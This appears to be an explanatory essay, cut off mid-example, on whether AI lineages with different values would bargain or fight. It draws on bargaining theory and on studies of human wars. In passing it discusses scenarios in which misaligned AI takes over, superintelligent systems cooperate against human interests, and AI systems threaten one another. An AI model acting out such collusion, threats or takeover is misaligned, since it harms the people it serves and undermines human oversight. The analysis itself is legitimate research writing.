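# Conflict and Bargaining Failure Between AI Lineages With Different Values

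## Why would differing values among AI systems be a hedge, and how could conflict undo it?

Researchers use "values" or "aims" for the outcomes that an AI system steers towards when it acts on its own. A system is aligned when its values accord with humanity's and misaligned otherwise. Early writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI from doing serious harm, mostly imagined one very capable system and asked how to align it. Later writers have also considered a world with many capable systems that have different aims. Some of them think such a world is safer, since one mistake about values would not determine the whole future. Others expect that these systems would threaten and fight one another, and that the damage could outweigh the protection. Both groups draw on bargaining theory, a branch of economics and political science that explains how parties divide what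 they both want and why they sometimes fight over it.

### Lineages and poles

A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model behaves roughly as they wish. A copy of the file has the same values as the original, but a successor model inherits values less exactly. Developers already use existing models to write training examples for new ones and to grade their answers, and this can pass on the older model's leanings whether or not anyone intends it. If AI systems come to do most of the research, an older system may help decide what a newer one should value. An AI lineage is a line of copies and successors that inherit their values from one another. These values can last as long as the lineage does, even if each program runs for only a few months.

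Lineages could differ by design or by accident. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so the most powerful systems will probably answer to governments seeking influence abroad. Training can also go wrong in a different way in each laboratory. But these differences might not last. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that AI systems could share weights directly, much as bacteria swap genes, which could make them more alike.

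The terms for how power is spread among lineages come from international relations. According to the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), published on the effective altruism movement's online forum, scholars call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two, or more than two centres of power, though some use "multipolar" for any world that is not unipolar. Writers on AI mostly follow this broader use. They call a world unipolar if a single AI system or bloc holds decisive power and multipolar if several do, whether those are three rival systems or millions trading in markets.

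### The argument for the hedge

The diversity hedge is the policy of keeping several value systems in power, so that a mistake in one does not determine the whole future. The mistake might be technical, if developers aim at good values but training instils something else, or moral, if training works perfectly but the people in charge have chosen bad values. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on decentralised AI, includes the moral danger in its case against central control. The first unipolar risk it lists is the permanent lock-in of values that large parts of the world's population reject.

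Millidge's version of the argument is about technical mistakes. If one system will control everything, its makers get only one attempt at aligning it, and engineers almost never solve a hard problem without feedback. He doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors. Developers found methods that work reasonably well through years of trial and error on earlier models. If many systems hold roughly equal power, developers who fail with one can do better with the next.

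In a draft paper on how many superintelligent systems will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple version of the argument. Suppose each new artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which they mean a system with general abilities that plans strategically and seeks power) has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a future run on its behalf. If a large population of AGIs survives, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that about a tenth are aligned, so humanity has advocates among the powerful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case. They add that even a mostly misaligned population leaves humans some influence, because humans could join coalitions, as small states often do to gain influence.

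Aligned systems hold a tenth of power on average in both worlds, but differing values give them that tenth for certain instead of a one-in-ten chance of holding all of it. Whether this is better depends on how much a small share can achieve. If every additional unit of resources is equally valuable, the two are worth exactly the same and the hedge gains nothing. But if most of what matters needs only a modest part of the available resources, a certain tenth may secure nearly all of it. Human survival, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main concern, seems to need very little.

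The thought experiment also needs a large population of lineages that fail independently. If each lineage has a ten percent chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 81 percent with two lineages, about 35 percent with ten, and less than one percent with fifty. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues similarly state in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* that the probability of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that the agents are independent and their objectives unrelated. Those are strong conditions, because rival companies train on much of the same text with similar methods. If one flaw in those methods spoils every lineage at once, adding lineages does not improve safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention an "alignment tax", a small loss of capability from the extra constraints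 on an aligned system, so if a tenth of the population is aligned, it could hold less than a tenth of the power.

Zenil's group goes further than the two philosophers and would create the diversity on purpose. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues propose "agentic neurodivergence", in which designers would give agents different objectives. One would maximise overall benefit, another would follow moral rules, a third would seek truth and a fourth would seek novelty. The agents would compete and cooperate without a central controller, and humans would side with whichever were closest to human interests at the time.

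The group gives up on one well-aligned system because of a mathematical argument. They describe an agent that simulates a computer program and whose behaviour settles down only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so no general method can tell, for every agent, whether its behaviour will settle. This rules out a single test that works on all possible agents, but it leaves open the possibility of good evidence about a particular agent. The theorem also doesn't establish that any given system will be misaligned, so it supports "misalignment is inevitable" less strongly than the group claims.

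The group also ran ten debates on ethical questions, with 1,029 comments in all. In one arrangement, a human expert tried to push commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, towards extreme positions. In the other, two openly available models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as provocateurs among other open models. The commercial models kept to a few positions and seldom shifted, which also made them harder to correct if they were already off course, according to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026). The open models spread over more than twelve clusters of opinion and changed their views often. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open group is more resilient, but their reported results cover only what models wrote in debate, not whether a diverse population could stop a harmful agent from acting. The finding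 can also be read as a warning, since two hostile models swayed most of the others, and the group concedes that such divergence needs control.

### A share of power, or shelter under common rules

Diversity might protect people if at least one lineage has good values, holds a share of power and resources, and uses them well. If ten lineages divide the future and all ten have the wrong aims, the result may contain no more of what humans care about than if one of them controlled all of it.

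If AI systems want different things and none can crush the rest, they have reason to agree to respect property, keep promises and leave one another alone, and weaker parties, including people, might live safely under the same rules. Millidge notes that ownership means something only when many independent agents trade under shared law, because under a single ruling system people keep what they own only as long as that system allows it. The Foresight Institute's post describes rights, contracts and institutions as tools that humans developed over centuries to reward cooperation and deter interference, and proposes extending them to AI systems.

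Whether rules that protect the weak would also protect humans depends on why the strong follow them. A lineage that could become weak has a selfish reason to want such rules, but one that never expects to be as weak as humans does not, and it may prefer rules that cover only its peers. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on how to claim African territory without fighting each other, and no African ruler took part. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) raises a similar worry that superintelligent systems may find it rational to cooperate with one another at the expense of human interests. Peace among lineages is therefore not enough by itself to ensure that the rules protect humans.

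### What conflict would do to the hedge

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise the main objection to their own view, which is that many powerful systems might fall into "long-term ineffectual warfare". Humanity could then end up as a "civilian casualty" even if a good number of the systems were aligned.

Two equally strong lineages, A and B, both want a stock of 100 units of energy. A would use it to run as many digital minds as possible, and B would use it to restore wild habitats. They can bargain, by looking for a division that both accept, or they can fight. A fight would use up 30 units and leave each side with an expected 35. Any division that gives both more than 35 is better for both than fighting, so A's share could lie anywhere between 35 and 65. The set of such divisions is the bargaining range. A fight here would be a costly conflict, which is an outcome that every party likes less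 than some other outcome open to them. If A and B fight even though a bargaining range exists, that is a bargaining failure.

Now suppose A is first to make a commitment, a binding and visible limit on its own later choices. It changes its own software, in a way that B can inspect, so that it will fight unless it receives 60 units. B now does better to take 40 than to fight for 35, so A has gained by giving up its freedom to compromise. If B had bound itself to demand 60 at the same moment, the demands would have added up to 120 and the two would have fought automatically.

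A threat is a commitment to do something harmful, which one would not otherwise want to do, unless the other side concedes. For example, A might commit to poisoning a forest that B treasures unless B hands over 20 more units. Poisoning the forest would do nothing for A's digital minds and would use some of A's energy, so A makes the threat only to pressure B. If B refuses, A carries out the threat, which harms B and gains A nothing.

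Fights and executed threats differ in kind from a bad share. Suppose B is the lineage whose values humans would endorse. A peaceful division that leaves B with only 40 units is disappointing, but those 40 units still go to something good and the other 60 at least serve A. In a fight, 30 units serve nobody. An executed threat can be even worse. If B cared about preventing suffering, A could threaten to create some, and carrying out that threat would leave the world worse by B's standards than if the resources had vanished. The hedge secures a minimum for good values only as long as the other lineages do not attack it.

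Having more lineages may also weaken the hedge by making conflict more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that peace among several AGIs probably requires that every one of them expects confrontation to leave it worse off. A single exception would force the others to react and could set off a cascade. The paper's proofs cover only one AGI facing one human side, so the extension to many agents remains a guess. If it is right, each added lineage is another chance of an exception. If each of ten lineages has an independent ten percent chance of having reason to attack, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will, the same as the chance that at least one of ten lineages is aligned in the thought experiment.

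Millidge would reply that one rogue need not be a catastrophe. Human societies are mostly peaceful despite having criminals, and a majority of aligned systems could contain a rogue AI as long as attack is not much easier than defence. If attack is much easier, he accepts that a single misaligned system might do immense damage or take over. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues are less worried because they trace human conflict to evolved drives for survival and competition, which they think AI systems will mostly lack unless someone programs them in. The energy example suggests that this is too optimistic, because A and B could fight simply because they want the same units for different purposes.

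In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that wars between AI and humanity are a serious possibility, partly because each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength and intentions. It is unclear how far this applies to two AI lineages, since AI systems might be able to read one another's code. In a draft that mostly models whether the first capable system can attack before later ones have built their defences, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that AGIs will not bargain their way out of conflict. They still prefer many systems to one. In their model, a finished defence wards off every later attack, so a failed bargain need not lead to an endless war, though it may well end with a single winner.

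The unipolar alternative also risks war, because a rival that expects one project to take over the world may strike first. The Foresight Institute's post counts such strikes among the dangers of that path. Anyone who rejects the hedge for fear of conflict therefore has to compare conflict among lineages that already coexist with conflict on the way to a single ruler. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many systems tentative. They grant that if persistent conflict is likely enough, humanity might be safer taking a single gamble on whether one ruling system is aligned, but they do not estimate how likely such conflict is.

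## Do groups with different values have more to fight over?

Whether lineages with different aims fight depends partly on what they have to fight over, and different aims don't always give them more. *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2013) illustrates this with two people in a room. If the room holds a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich, two people with the same tastes may fight over the chicken, while people with different tastes can each take the one they like. If it holds a television that both must watch, people with the same tastes agree on a programme, while people with different tastes fight over the remote control.

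Economists call the sandwich a rival good, because whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else, and the television a public good, because both people get whatever is on the screen. For AI lineages, energy and matter would be rival goods. A law that binds every lineage would be a public good, as would a rule about which kinds of minds anyone may create. Lineages that want different things could therefore have less to fight over when goods are rival and more when they are public. They could also trade, like two people who have each picked up the sandwich the other prefers.

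### When a sure deal beats a gamble

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. The winner will impose its values everywhere. Tomasik scores total victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so with even odds each side's expected score is 50.

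The two movements could make a deal instead. The welfarists might remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They might keep some of every species and add lifelike robots, or simulated wildlife that does not suffer. Tomasik guesses that each side would score this outcome at about 60, which is better for both than an even chance of 100 or nothing.

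A graph with the welfarists' score on one axis and the ecologists' score on the other shows when such deals exist. The expected scores from a fight at different odds lie on a straight line, because any gain in one side's chance of winning is an equal loss in the other's. If the possible deals lie on a curve that bulges above this line, some deals are better for both sides than fighting. In Tomasik's sample curve, the ecologists' score is 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' score. The ecologists lose only one point as the welfarists' score rises from 0 to 10, but 19 points as it rises from 90 to 100. At even odds, any deal that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71 points is better for both sides than fighting. This bargaining range exists even though Tomasik's race does no damage, whereas the whole range in the earlier energy example came from the 30 units that a fight would destroy.

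When one side is more powerful, a deal can still benefit both, but its terms favor the stronger side. Suppose that the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. Tomasik applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Under that deal, the welfarists get about 34 points out of 100 and the ecologists get about 88. This is about 14 points more than the welfarists would expect from fighting, and about 8 more for the ecologists.

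The curve bulges if the two sides care most about different resources. Tomasik's example is a race between a system that wants to fill the universe with flourishing minds and one that wants to fill it with paperclips. Minds need energy from stars and paperclips need iron and carbon from planets, so both do better if the first trades some of its planets for some of the second's stars. The curve also bulges if at least one side has diminishing returns, meaning it values its first units of resources more than later ones.

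The curve is straight if every unit of resources counts the same to both sides and no unit can serve both. A paperclip maximiser with a two-thirds chance of beating a staple maximiser then gains nothing by accepting a sure two-thirds of the universe instead of fighting. Tomasik adds that the curve changes shape if someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside, because the staple maximiser can then offer paperclips while giving up few staples.

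Some agents would rather gamble on getting everything than accept an even split. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of having everything, while an even chance of everything is worth half. He thinks such agents are rare. But one with real power might turn down a fair split unless a fight would be very destructive.

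### Satiable, linear and resource-compatible values

Values are satiable if limited resources can nearly satisfy them, and linear if each further unit of resources matters as much as the last. Tomasik's example of a satiable agent is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps a few backups, and has little use for other galaxies. She would give up a small chance of ruling everything for a guarantee of that one copy, much as people buy insurance.

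A deal can be attractive to both sides even if only one of them is satiable. Suppose a satiable lineage has a 10 percent chance of winning control of 100 units and needs only 2 of them to get nearly everything it wants. Its linear rival has a 90 percent chance, so it expects 90 units from a fight. If they agree to give the satiable lineage 3 units, it gets nearly everything it wants and its rival gets 97 units. Both do better than they would expect to by fighting, even if the fight would destroy nothing.

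*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, describes a similar deal. Most people might be content with a Milky Way full of good human lives, while a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy it can reach, each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. The essay also describes trades between groups that care about different places, discount the future at different rates or tolerate risk differently.

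Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same resources can nearly satisfy both. Forethought gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They could build a society of people who are both blissful and wise, and each group might value that far more than sole control of half the resources. Forethought calls such an outcome a hybrid good. It is possible even if each group thinks the other's favourite future is nearly worthless.

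A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards, even though those standards differ. In Forethought's example, one person cares a lot about recycling and another about litter, so the first stops littering in return for the second starting to recycle. The trade is possible only because each cares about what the other does.

Forethought is much less hopeful about trade between two linear value systems that don't discount the future. If each has its own very particular idea of the best use of a unit of matter, a compromise use will probably be poor by both standards. Each side then does about as well by keeping its own resources as by trading.

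Groups whose linear views differ only in detail may gain least from trading with each other. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods in one act, and they want the same resources for the same kind of activity, so each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia. Forethought makes a related point about two classical utilitarians, who both believe the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. They may still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and each may therefore think the other's ideal universe wastes most of its potential.

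Small gains from trade don't always make a fight likely, though. If Annie thinks a universe devoted to Bob's god is 80 percent as good as one devoted to hers, an even split is worth 90 to her, and so is an even chance of winning everything. She gains nothing by trading, but she also loses little if Bob wins, so she has no reason to risk much in a fight. Annie and Bob become dangerous to each other if the detail they disagree about determines nearly all the value. In that case, only the cost of fighting makes a deal worthwhile. In the energy example, fighting destroyed 30 units, so both sides preferred any share between 35 and 65 to a fight. If a fight destroyed only 2, they would have to agree on a share between 49 and 51.

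So it matters how common linear values will be. Few people have linear aims now, and Forethought thinks those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But once people are millions of times richer, they will have met their ordinary needs and may turn to whatever they still want more of, whether that is happiness for others or more copies of themselves, shrines in their own honour or galaxies to own. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with nearly linear preferences as among people in general, which could still leave them a small minority of that group. It also notes that an early deal might satisfy people by covering needs that take few resources to meet, while the same people might be much harder to satisfy once they are rich.

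The distinction between satiable and linear values also matters for the diversity hedge, since a small but certain share is better than a gamble on getting everything only for values that are at least partly satiable. Lineages with such values will also settle most readily for a small share, and even a linear rival could give it to them with little loss. If the right values are linear, peace with other linear lineages depends on how much fighting would lose them, or on their happening to want some of the same things.

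### Caring how others live

So far we have assumed that each side cares only about what it gets. But many people also care about what happens on land they don't own. Someone who opposes cruelty to animals opposes it in other countries too, and a lineage that wants to prevent suffering might want to prevent it everywhere. Giving such a lineage its own territory would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

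Tomasik compares the problem to pollution. Suppose many factions run learning programs that suffer, because the alternatives use slightly more resources. A faction that wants to prevent suffering could give the others stars and planets it might otherwise have won, in exchange for switching programs. This is also a moral trade, and it works well if switching takes few resources and matters a great deal to the faction that wants it. In another of his scenarios, a robotics company trains its machines with a painful but effective method, and campaigners want to ban it. They agree that the company may use the method only if it convinces an ethics committee of a clear need.

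Such bargains are harder to strike over sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods. Tomasik reports that people offered money to give up a sacred value seem to become less willing to compromise, although they may concede one sacred value in return for another. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban something that it only mildly dislikes but that a minority values above everything else. A lineage that cares what others do also faces a danger that indifferent lineages don't, because others can threaten to do things it objects to.

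Some goals depend on how much a rival has. Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rival owns. If two lineages each want to have more than the other, no division satisfies both, however much there is to divide.

### Wars between states

Spolaore and Wacziarg tested whether groups that want the same things are more likely to fight over them, using wars between states, which are mostly about territory and natural resources. In their model, populations split over time and each new population inherits its parent's preferences with some variation, much as AI lineages might. Populations that split recently are therefore more likely to want the same things.

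In the model, one state controls a prize, such as a province, and a second state can challenge for it. The prize is one of two types, and each state prefers one type. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a state that prefers its type and 40 to one that doesn't, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war does 30 worth of damage to each side. A state that prefers the prize's type expects to gain 20 from fighting, while a state that prefers the other type expects to lose 10 and backs down. War breaks out only if both states prefer the type in dispute. If each population has a 90 percent chance of inheriting its parent's preference, two "sibling" populations want the same type 82 percent of the time and two "cousins" about 70 percent, so war is more likely between siblings. Because the basic version doesn't let the states divide the prize, it shows what they have to fight over but doesn't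 explain why they would fail to reach a deal.

Spolaore and Wacziarg studied conflicts from 1816 to 2001 between 13,175 pairs of countries. They measured relatedness by genetic distance, which estimates how long ago two populations had common ancestors. It compares genes that change at random and give no known advantage, so a larger difference means a longer separation. Only 275 pairs fought a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths. Almost 54 percent of those wars were between countries in the most closely related quarter of pairs. The most distant quarter had only ten, and seven of them involved South Africa, which counted as distant from European countries because its population was mostly African, even though a European elite ran its foreign policy.

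Related peoples often live next to each other, and neighbours have more chances to fight. Without any adjustment, pairs of countries one standard deviation further apart genetically were 69 percent less likely to have ever been in armed conflict. Once Spolaore and Wacziarg accounted for shared borders, distance, access to the same sea, colonial ties and several other factors, the reduction shrank to about 24 percent. For an average pair, this corresponds to a drop in the chance of conflict over nearly two centuries from roughly 5.6 percent to 4.3 percent. The pattern also appeared among European countries alone and after the Cold War. The economists corrected for errors in the modern genetic distances by using distances between the populations that lived in each country in 1500, before the great migrations. This raised the estimate to about 37 percent.

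The link seems fairly robust, but the reason for it is uncertain. The 2009 version of Spolaore and Wacziarg's *War and Relatedness* argued that related populations interact more and so have more issues to dispute. The 2013 version mainly attributed the link to shared preferences. The published version (2016) kept this explanation and added that rulers prefer to conquer people like their own, because they expect fewer disagreements about how to govern them. If frequent contact is the real cause, we can learn little about values from the data. Conquest may also work differently for AI lineages, since a lineage that could replace a defeated rival with copies of itself would not need subjects who already agreed with it.

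### Civil conflict and the kind of prize

Wars within a country are more often about who runs it, so public goods such as government policy matter more in them. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2017), in *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict*, expect groups that differ more to fight more over public goods, and similar groups to fight more over rival ones. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested a related idea on civil conflicts in 138 countries between 1960 and 2008.

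Groups can fight over private prizes, such as oil money or government jobs, or public prizes, such as political power or the dominance of one religion. The winners divide a private prize among themselves, and the losers don't care which group beat them. With a public prize, the losers have to live under the winners' choices, so they lose more if the winners' values are further from their own.

The kind of division that matters should therefore depend on the prize. Fractionalization is the chance that two random people belong to different groups. It is 0.5 in a country with two equal groups and 0.9 in one with ten. Polarization is highest when a few large groups are far apart. It is the sum of n²ᵢ × nⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs of groups, where n is a group's share of the population and d is the distance between the two groups' preferences. If every distance is 1, polarization is 0.25 with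 two equal groups and 0.09 with ten.

In the model of Esteban and colleagues, the intensity of conflict is roughly λP + (1 − λ)F when members of a group care about each other's welfare as much as their own. P is polarization, F is fractionalization and λ is the share of the prize that is public. Less loyal members leave more of the fighting to others, which weakens the effects of polarization and fractionalization on conflict. Copies of one AI system might do little of this if they all want the same outcome, so in this model a lineage could fight harder than a human group of the same size.

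Esteban and colleagues counted a country as in conflict during a five-year period if a conflict with its government killed at least 25 people in battle in any one of those years. After they controlled for population, income, terrain, earlier conflict and several other factors, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised the estimated chance of conflict from about 13 to 29 percent. The same change in fractionalization raised it from about 12 to 25 percent.

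They also tested whether the type of prize mattered. They used oil reserves as a proxy for private prizes, and a measure of rulers' power over everyone else, scaled by national income, as a proxy for public ones. Polarization was more strongly linked to conflict where the prize looked more public, and fractionalization where it looked more private. Once they added these interaction terms, polarization and fractionalization were no longer significant on their own, as the theory predicts. The journal version, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray's *Ethnicity and Conflict* (2012), reports the same general pattern.

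The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, whose work Esteban and colleagues discuss, found no support for the common belief that ethnic diversity is a major and direct cause of civil war. They measured fractionalization but not polarization, which may explain part of the difference between their results and those of Esteban and colleagues. But when Esteban and colleagues treated every language as a separate group, fractionalization no longer reliably predicted conflict, while polarization still did. They also point out that China, Haiti and Korea had serious conflicts with little ethnic division.

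The size of the groups that fight may depend on the prize too. Mayoral and Ray, in *Groups in conflict*, predict that small groups will fight over private prizes and large groups over public ones. A private prize is divided among the winners, so each gets more if there are fewer of them, but a new law or an official religion is worth as much to each supporter however many there are. If the same holds for AI, a few large blocs would be more likely to fight over common rules, and many small lineages over resources they can divide.

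### From ancestry and language to values

None of these studies measured values directly. The best evidence that genetic distance tracks values comes from a comparison of European populations by the economist Klaus Desmet and colleagues, which Spolaore and Wacziarg cite. Populations that were genetically closer gave more similar answers to 430 questions about norms and culture, even after the researchers allowed for language and geography. This supports using genetic distance as a rough guide to average differences in values between peoples, at least in Europe, but it doesn't show that those differences caused the wars. Genetic distance is also easy to confuse with genetic diversity, which is variation within one population, as Collins explains in *Does genetic diversity increase conflict?*

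Esteban and colleagues used the distance between languages because they had no data on what each group wanted from government. Such data would also have made it hard to separate cause from effect, since years of fighting can drive groups' attitudes apart. They placed languages on a family tree with up to fifteen branchings and counted how many branches two languages share. Spanish and Catalan share their first seven, while Spanish and Basque share none. The method captures old cultural splits, but the distance between two groups' languages doesn't always match how much they disagree about politics or other matters.

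Generalizing from human groups to AI lineages is an even larger step. In the sandwich example, people with different tastes leave each other alone because they want different objects. Lineages with very different aims may still want the same objects, as the two in the energy example do, because energy and matter are useful for almost anything. So although more distant human populations seem to fight less, the same may not be true of lineages unless their aims require different resources or very few. The distinction between what a group wants for itself and what it wants everyone else to do carries over best.

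| Pair of value systems | Example | Conflict the pair invites |
|---|---|---|
| Both satiable, both indifferent to what others do | Each wants one planet | Little once there is enough for both, though they may compete while resources are scarce |
| One satiable, one linear, both indifferent | One wants to preserve Earth, the other wants as many paperclips as possible | A dispute over a small share that the linear side can afford to give up; the satiable side is in danger if it has no power to bargain with |
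| Both linear, both indifferent, different needs | One needs stars, the other needs planets | Haggling over the terms of trade |
| Both linear, both indifferent, same needs | Annie and Bob, with different gods | A contest for every unit, in which only the cost of fighting makes a deal worthwhile |
| One satiable and concerned with what others do, one linear and indifferent | One wants no suffering anywhere, the other runs programs that suffer | A dispute over common rules; the concerned side can pay for change but is open to threats |
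| Both linear, both concerned with what others do | Two faiths, each of which thinks the other's worship makes the world worse | A contest over both resources and rules, with the least room for a deal |

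## Why would capable agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

War destroys resources, so even two linear lineages that want the same ones, like Annie and Bob with their different gods, would both do better to divide them peacefully in the shares they could expect from fighting. To explain a war between them, we therefore need a reason why they failed to settle, as well as a reason why one wanted what the other had. Political scientists have long asked why states fail to settle. Some of their answers depend on anger, pride or leaders who send others to die, and these may not apply to very capable AI systems. Other answers hold even if both sides reason perfectly.

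### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from two states, A and B, that both want a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, on the same scale as the prize. A therefore expects p − a from a war, and B expects 1 − p − b.

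Now suppose they divide the prize, so that A gets x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, that is, if x is less than p + b. Every division that gives A between p − a and p + b is better for both than war. The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting costs anything. In the energy example, p was 0.5 and a fight cost each side 0.15 of the stock, so the range was 35 to 65 units.

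Unequal strength moves the range of mutually acceptable deals in the stronger side's favour but doesn't remove it. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning and each side would lose 0.05 of the value in dispute by fighting, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.85 and 0.95 of that value to war. A deal is less assured when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because that side may lose almost nothing by fighting. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills, where there is no bargaining for a theory to explain.

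The result assumes that the two sides agree on p, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely. Even so, it undermines several familiar explanations of war. Fearon points out that the lack of a world government, which many writers blame for war, doesn't explain why two states would fight when a deal would leave both better off. The same objection applies to the claim that AI lineages would fight because no higher authority could restrain them.

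Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. They may have private information and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton applies both causes to AI systems that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own standards. Clifton adds a third cause, miscoordination, which mainly happens when agents bind themselves to demands that clash. The appendix gives an informal argument that these three causes cover everything but a few far-fetched cases, such as an agent that won't cooperate because it suspects that others punish cooperators. The list covers only conflicts that both sides regret, and an agent that hates its rival enough may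 not regret fighting.

### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Suppose A and B are equally strong, so A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.5. War would cost A 0.1. B's cost, b, is either 0.1 or 0.4. B knows which, but A knows only that the lower cost has probability q. A names the share it wants, and B can accept or fight. B accepts any demand up to p + b, which is 0.6 if its cost is low and 0.9 if its cost is high.

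If A asks for 0.6, B accepts whether its cost is high or low. If A asks for 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is high. If B's cost is low, which has probability q, B fights, and A expects 0.4 from the war. On average, the larger demand is worth 0.4q + 0.9(1 − q) to A, or 0.9 − 0.5q. This is more than 0.6 whenever q is below 0.6, so A makes the larger demand. At q = 0.5, for example, that demand is worth 0.65 to A and leads to war half the time. A knowingly risks a war that it could have avoided by asking for less.

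A is more willing to risk war when its own cost of fighting is low. If that cost were zero, it would demand 0.9 whenever q was below 0.75, and if it were 0.3, only when q was below about 0.43. Fearon proves a more general version in which B's cost can take any value in a continuous range. If A's own cost is small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war, even if the two sides agree about who would win. A side's cost in this model also reflects how much it cares about the prize, so a lineage could create the same risk by misjudging its rival's values alone.

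A can't learn B's cost of war by asking, because B would claim a low cost whatever the truth. B ends up with 0.4 if A believes that its cost is low and with 0.1 if A believes that it is high. Fearon shows that if such announcements cost nothing to make, they change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least when A doesn't choose its demand at random. To learn anything, A needs a signal that B would not want to send if its cost of war were high. States send such signals by mobilising troops or stationing them abroad, and these steps can themselves make war more likely.

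In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing.

Strength is even harder to reveal than willingness to fight, because proving an advantage can destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about its own reformed army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. Fearon explains that Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and that explaining how it planned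 to win would have helped Russia prepare. An AI lineage that had found a flaw in its rival's software would face the same problem, because the rival would repair the flaw as soon as the lineage proved that it could exploit it.

If both sides overestimate their chances, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting can vanish. Fearon imagines two people who can either split 100 dollars by agreement or each pay 20 dollars to fight for all of it. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split gives both of them that much. But two perfectly rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, and each should treat the other's confidence as evidence about who would win. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because a rival stood firm. This suggests that limits on reasoning may explain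 more of these disagreements than private information does. If so, more capable agents should be somewhat better than human leaders at judging who would win, though they would have just as much reason to bluff.

A war can also be worth fighting for the reputation it earns. Fearon suggests that small nations such as Finland have fought losing wars against much larger ones partly to show that they were hard to subdue. If there are ten lineages, eight others can watch any dispute between two, and a lineage that gives way once may expect demands from all of them. So a fight that would make no sense between two isolated lineages could make sense when others are watching.

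### When power is about to shift

Some wars must have a cause that better information cannot remove. If hidden information were the only problem, enemies should make peace once they understood each other, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that this doesn't fit some of the most important cases. Civil wars often go on for many years, long after each side has learned what the other can do. And in 1939 Britain went to war as it grew more confident about what Hitler wanted, because it had concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

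Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. A has an 80 percent chance of winning now, but only a 20 percent chance in the second period. A war costs each side 0.1. If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Together they expect 1.8 out of a possible 2, so a deal could make both better off. For example, A could take the whole prize in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second, which would give A 1.6 and B 0.4.

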